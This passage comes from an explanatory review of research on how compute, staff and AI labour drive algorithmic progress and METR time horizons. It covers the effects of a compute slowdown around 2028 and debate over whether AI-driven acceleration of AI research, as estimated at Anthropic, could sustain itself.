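The exponent λ determines how much more researchers discover when they have more compute. A positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more effort as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by efficiency gives its growth rate:

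growth of efficiency ∝ experimental compute^λ ÷ efficiency^β

This growth rate is constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires λ × growth of experimental compute = β × growth of efficiency. Efficiency growth therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If efficiency grows more slowly than that, the top of the fraction grows faster than the bottom, and efficiency growth speeds up. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at recent rates of compute growth, efficiency growth closes half of any gap from its settled rate in only months.

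The ratio λ/β is the return to experimental compute. If developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate, and

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + return) × growth of compute

Dividing by the growth of compute gives the over-time slope, which is the same-recipe slope times one plus the return. With a return of 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite, the over-time slope is 0.885. Increasing training compute alone by a factor of ten makes the horizon 2.8 times longer, but increasing both training and experiment compute by a factor of ten eventually makes it 7.7 times longer. Comparing models of the same date leaves out most of the benefit of experiments, because the models share it.

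### Halving the growth of compute

Suppose compute growth slows from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, which halves it on a logarithmic scale. The effect on time horizons depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. In the "partly" row below, half of algorithmic progress comes from growing compute and half from other inputs that keep growing as before.

| Does algorithmic progress depend on compute? | Yearly gain in efficiency | Doubling time of the horizon | Fall in the horizon's growth |
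|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4.2× | 6.2 months | None |
| Not at all | 4.2× | 8.4 months | 26% |
| Partly | 2.9× | 10.0 months | 38% |
| Fully | 2.0× | 12.5 months | 50% |

If compute growth halved, the horizon would grow 19-fold over three years if algorithmic progress did not depend on compute, and 7-fold if it depended on compute fully, compared with 54-fold without a slowdown. Training compute explains about half of progress, so halving its growth would slow progress by about a quarter only if algorithms improved just as fast with less compute.

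Staff also contribute to algorithmic progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues assume that research depends two-thirds on staff and one-third on experimental compute, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff grew much more slowly than compute and so contributed little to the trend. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at frontier companies grew faster, two- to threefold a year, from 2023 to 2025. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year and compute 4.5-fold, the same formula implies that halving compute growth reduces the horizon's growth by about 39%. If AI systems could do the work of staff, labour could grow faster still, and slower compute growth would have a much smaller effect under the formula.

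### A slowdown around 2028

To project time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. For the years to 2030, they used the company's spending forecast, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that the amount of compute each dollar buys would keep growing at the historical rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

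AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029 on the old trend, and in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay a one-month horizon by seven years. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter today, so more of the progress still needed falls in the slow period. If the growth rate halved on some date, every later doubling would take twice as long. A milestone expected one year after that date would arrive one year late, and one expected five years after it would arrive five years late.

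The projections assume that the slope of 0.454 still holds for much larger models. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a curve that flattens as compute rises, which fitted their data slightly better. With that curve, the delay for a one-week horizon increased from two years to seven, because each further gain requires a larger multiple of compute while compute is growing slowly. The researchers therefore regard their main projections as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish.

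OpenAI's spending in 2026 cannot confirm or refute the projected slowdown, because the projection does not show growth slowing by then. Even the early part of the projection is hard to check, since Cunningham and colleagues note that there is little data on the training compute of models released after 2024. They cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, training compute can grow 4.5-fold a year only if the largest training runs keep getting longer or use a share of all chips that rises by about 36% a year, and neither can continue indefinitely. If R&D compute grew only as fast as the chip stock, then under the proportional theory a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about nine months.

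Growth in the chip stock could slow. Cunningham and colleagues point to local opposition in the United States, where developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But they also say that more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. A forecast that takes compute growth as given leaves out this effect, so it may be too pessimistic if AI keeps improving quickly, or too optimistic if disappointing models drive investors away.

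So far, time horizons have been growing faster, with METR's doubling time falling from 196 days for 2019 to 2025 to 89 days for models since 2024. Under the proportional theory, if R&D compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, it would have to grow 27-fold a year to explain the faster rate, which is far beyond the growth of the chip stock. The switch to reasoning models probably explains part of the gap. The theory describes a steady state and does not account for sudden improvements in methods, so it is more useful for estimating the effect of a compute slowdown, other things being equal, than for predicting the next year.

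### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, and that human or AI labour does not. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind their successors faster and faster without needing more chips. Two papers from autumn 2026 examine whether such a singularity could happen.

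Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their basic calculation, it requires that

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both grown about threefold a year. They use 6.5 for the last term, so a gain in research effort of 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be enough. To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four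 times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that recent points have added more than earlier ones.

The 6.5 is a cross-model slope, from a regression of ECI scores on log compute across many AI models, so better recipes may have inflated it. Ho and colleagues' average same-recipe slope is equivalent to about 4 points. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have improved, for which Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year. With research effort still growing threefold, the required gain per ECI point is:

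| ECI points per unit of log efficiency | Efficiency improving 3× a year | Efficiency improving 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 (cross-model slope) | 15% | 7% |
| 4.0 (same-recipe slope) | 25% | 12% |

The 9% estimate is enough in only one of the four cases. But the thresholds differ so much between the cases that a modest change in either assumption, or in the engineers' true productivity, could change that result.

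*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways AI can speed up research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute, the compute used to run trained models. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that still needed people would limit the pace of research. If only capability improved, developers would have to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Research therefore accelerates only if the returns to research effort exceed one for both capability and efficiency, so that each doubling of effort produces more than enough improvement to double it again.

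Tadepalli estimated a return of 3.45 for capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths. He estimated a return of 1.07 for efficiency by dividing its growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86. Both 95% intervals include values below one. In simulations that varied the inputs over the ranges in the literature, both returns exceeded one 49% of the time, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The growth of efficiency was the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

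These simulations do not test Whitfill and colleagues' theory, because Tadepalli leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues give a compute shortage as one of their main reasons for doubting a sustained acceleration. Some algorithmic gains also appear only at larger scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of algorithmic progress slowing by half when training compute stays constant. That would halve the return to research, which could be enough to prevent an intelligence explosion.

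Forethought is less worried about data. Developers now improve their data largely by using human experts and human-built software, neither of which could teach an AI that is already better than people. Such an AI would have to create its own training material, which is harder. But Forethought argues that this would make every later step harder by about the same amount, so each step might take 50% longer than it otherwise would and still be shorter than the one before.

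### Has the acceleration begun?

The strongest evidence for an AI-driven acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Evaluators spent eleven weeks examining its internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

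According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

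The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply five days later. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had forecast that slower growth in training compute and staff would slow progress, before counting any help from AI. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Even the most aggressive version of the project's forecasting model, from August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

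The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if the company could hire the best researchers in the world. Extending the recent pace of progress gives a date of July or September 2027, and extending engineers' own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement gives less support to the forecasts than it appears to. METR's report was the largest single influence on the change in the forecasts, and much of the reason for that change would disappear if the true speed-up were 1.3 instead of 1.9, which METR said would not surprise it.

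METR's conclusion about training compute also leaves open whether more compute for experiments contributed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If AI doubled effective labour while R&D compute stayed on its previous path, progress would be 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubled its R&D compute relative to that path, progress would be twice as fast. Counting the added compute separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%.

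If chips were scarce, the company could not double its compute, and the speed-up in this example would be 1.46 instead of 2. A forecast of a slowdown therefore needs to separate the speed-up that comes directly from AI from the part that depends on extra compute, even though one could argue that AI caused both, since the company bought the compute because of it.

With the same weights, Tadepalli's earlier estimate of the return falls from 1.07 to 0.95 if research effort includes experimental compute that grew threefold a year. If compute then stops growing, only the labour part of research can feed back into further progress. Self-sustaining acceleration would require labour's weight times the return to exceed one, but 0.55 × 0.95 is only about 0.52. On these assumptions, AI would speed up research for a while, but the acceleration would not sustain itself.

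In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) is more inclined to accept the apparent acceleration as real. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided the speed-up is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But an acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses chips at 50% of their maximum speed. AI may improve such code very quickly, but it can at most double the code's speed.

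### What would tell the two accounts apart?

The most direct test would change one input and hold the other fixed. A company could give some teams, chosen at random, twice as much research labour but no extra compute. Under the basic theory of Whitfill and colleagues, these teams would find better algorithms no faster than before. Under Greenblatt's formula, they would progress 1.46 times as fast. If labour were the only limit, they would progress about twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could make such an experiment cheaper by adding AI labour instead of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

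A real slowdown would also help distinguish the proportional theory from a self-sustaining acceleration. If late chips slowed the growth of a developer's R&D compute, its progress would slow by the same proportion under the proportional theory, mostly within months. In a self-sustaining acceleration, its models would keep improving faster and faster. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how much compute the developer uses for experiments and how much work its AI systems do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures.

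Researchers could also track how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If that amount fell faster each year while compute for experiments grew at a steady rate, the most likely explanation would be AI labour. If it fell faster only when developers ran more experiments, the most likely explanation would be the compute used for those experiments. Tracking this requires reliable figures for training compute after 2024, which Cunningham and colleagues say companies should release.

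AI systems that do research also run on chips, which complicates these comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026, so it must have started at 1% or less. A chip shortage would reduce both the experiments OpenAI can run and the AI researchers it can use, but the company can move chips from one use to the other. If progress sped up when it moved chips from experiments to AI researchers, labour had been the tighter limit, and if progress slowed, experiments had been.
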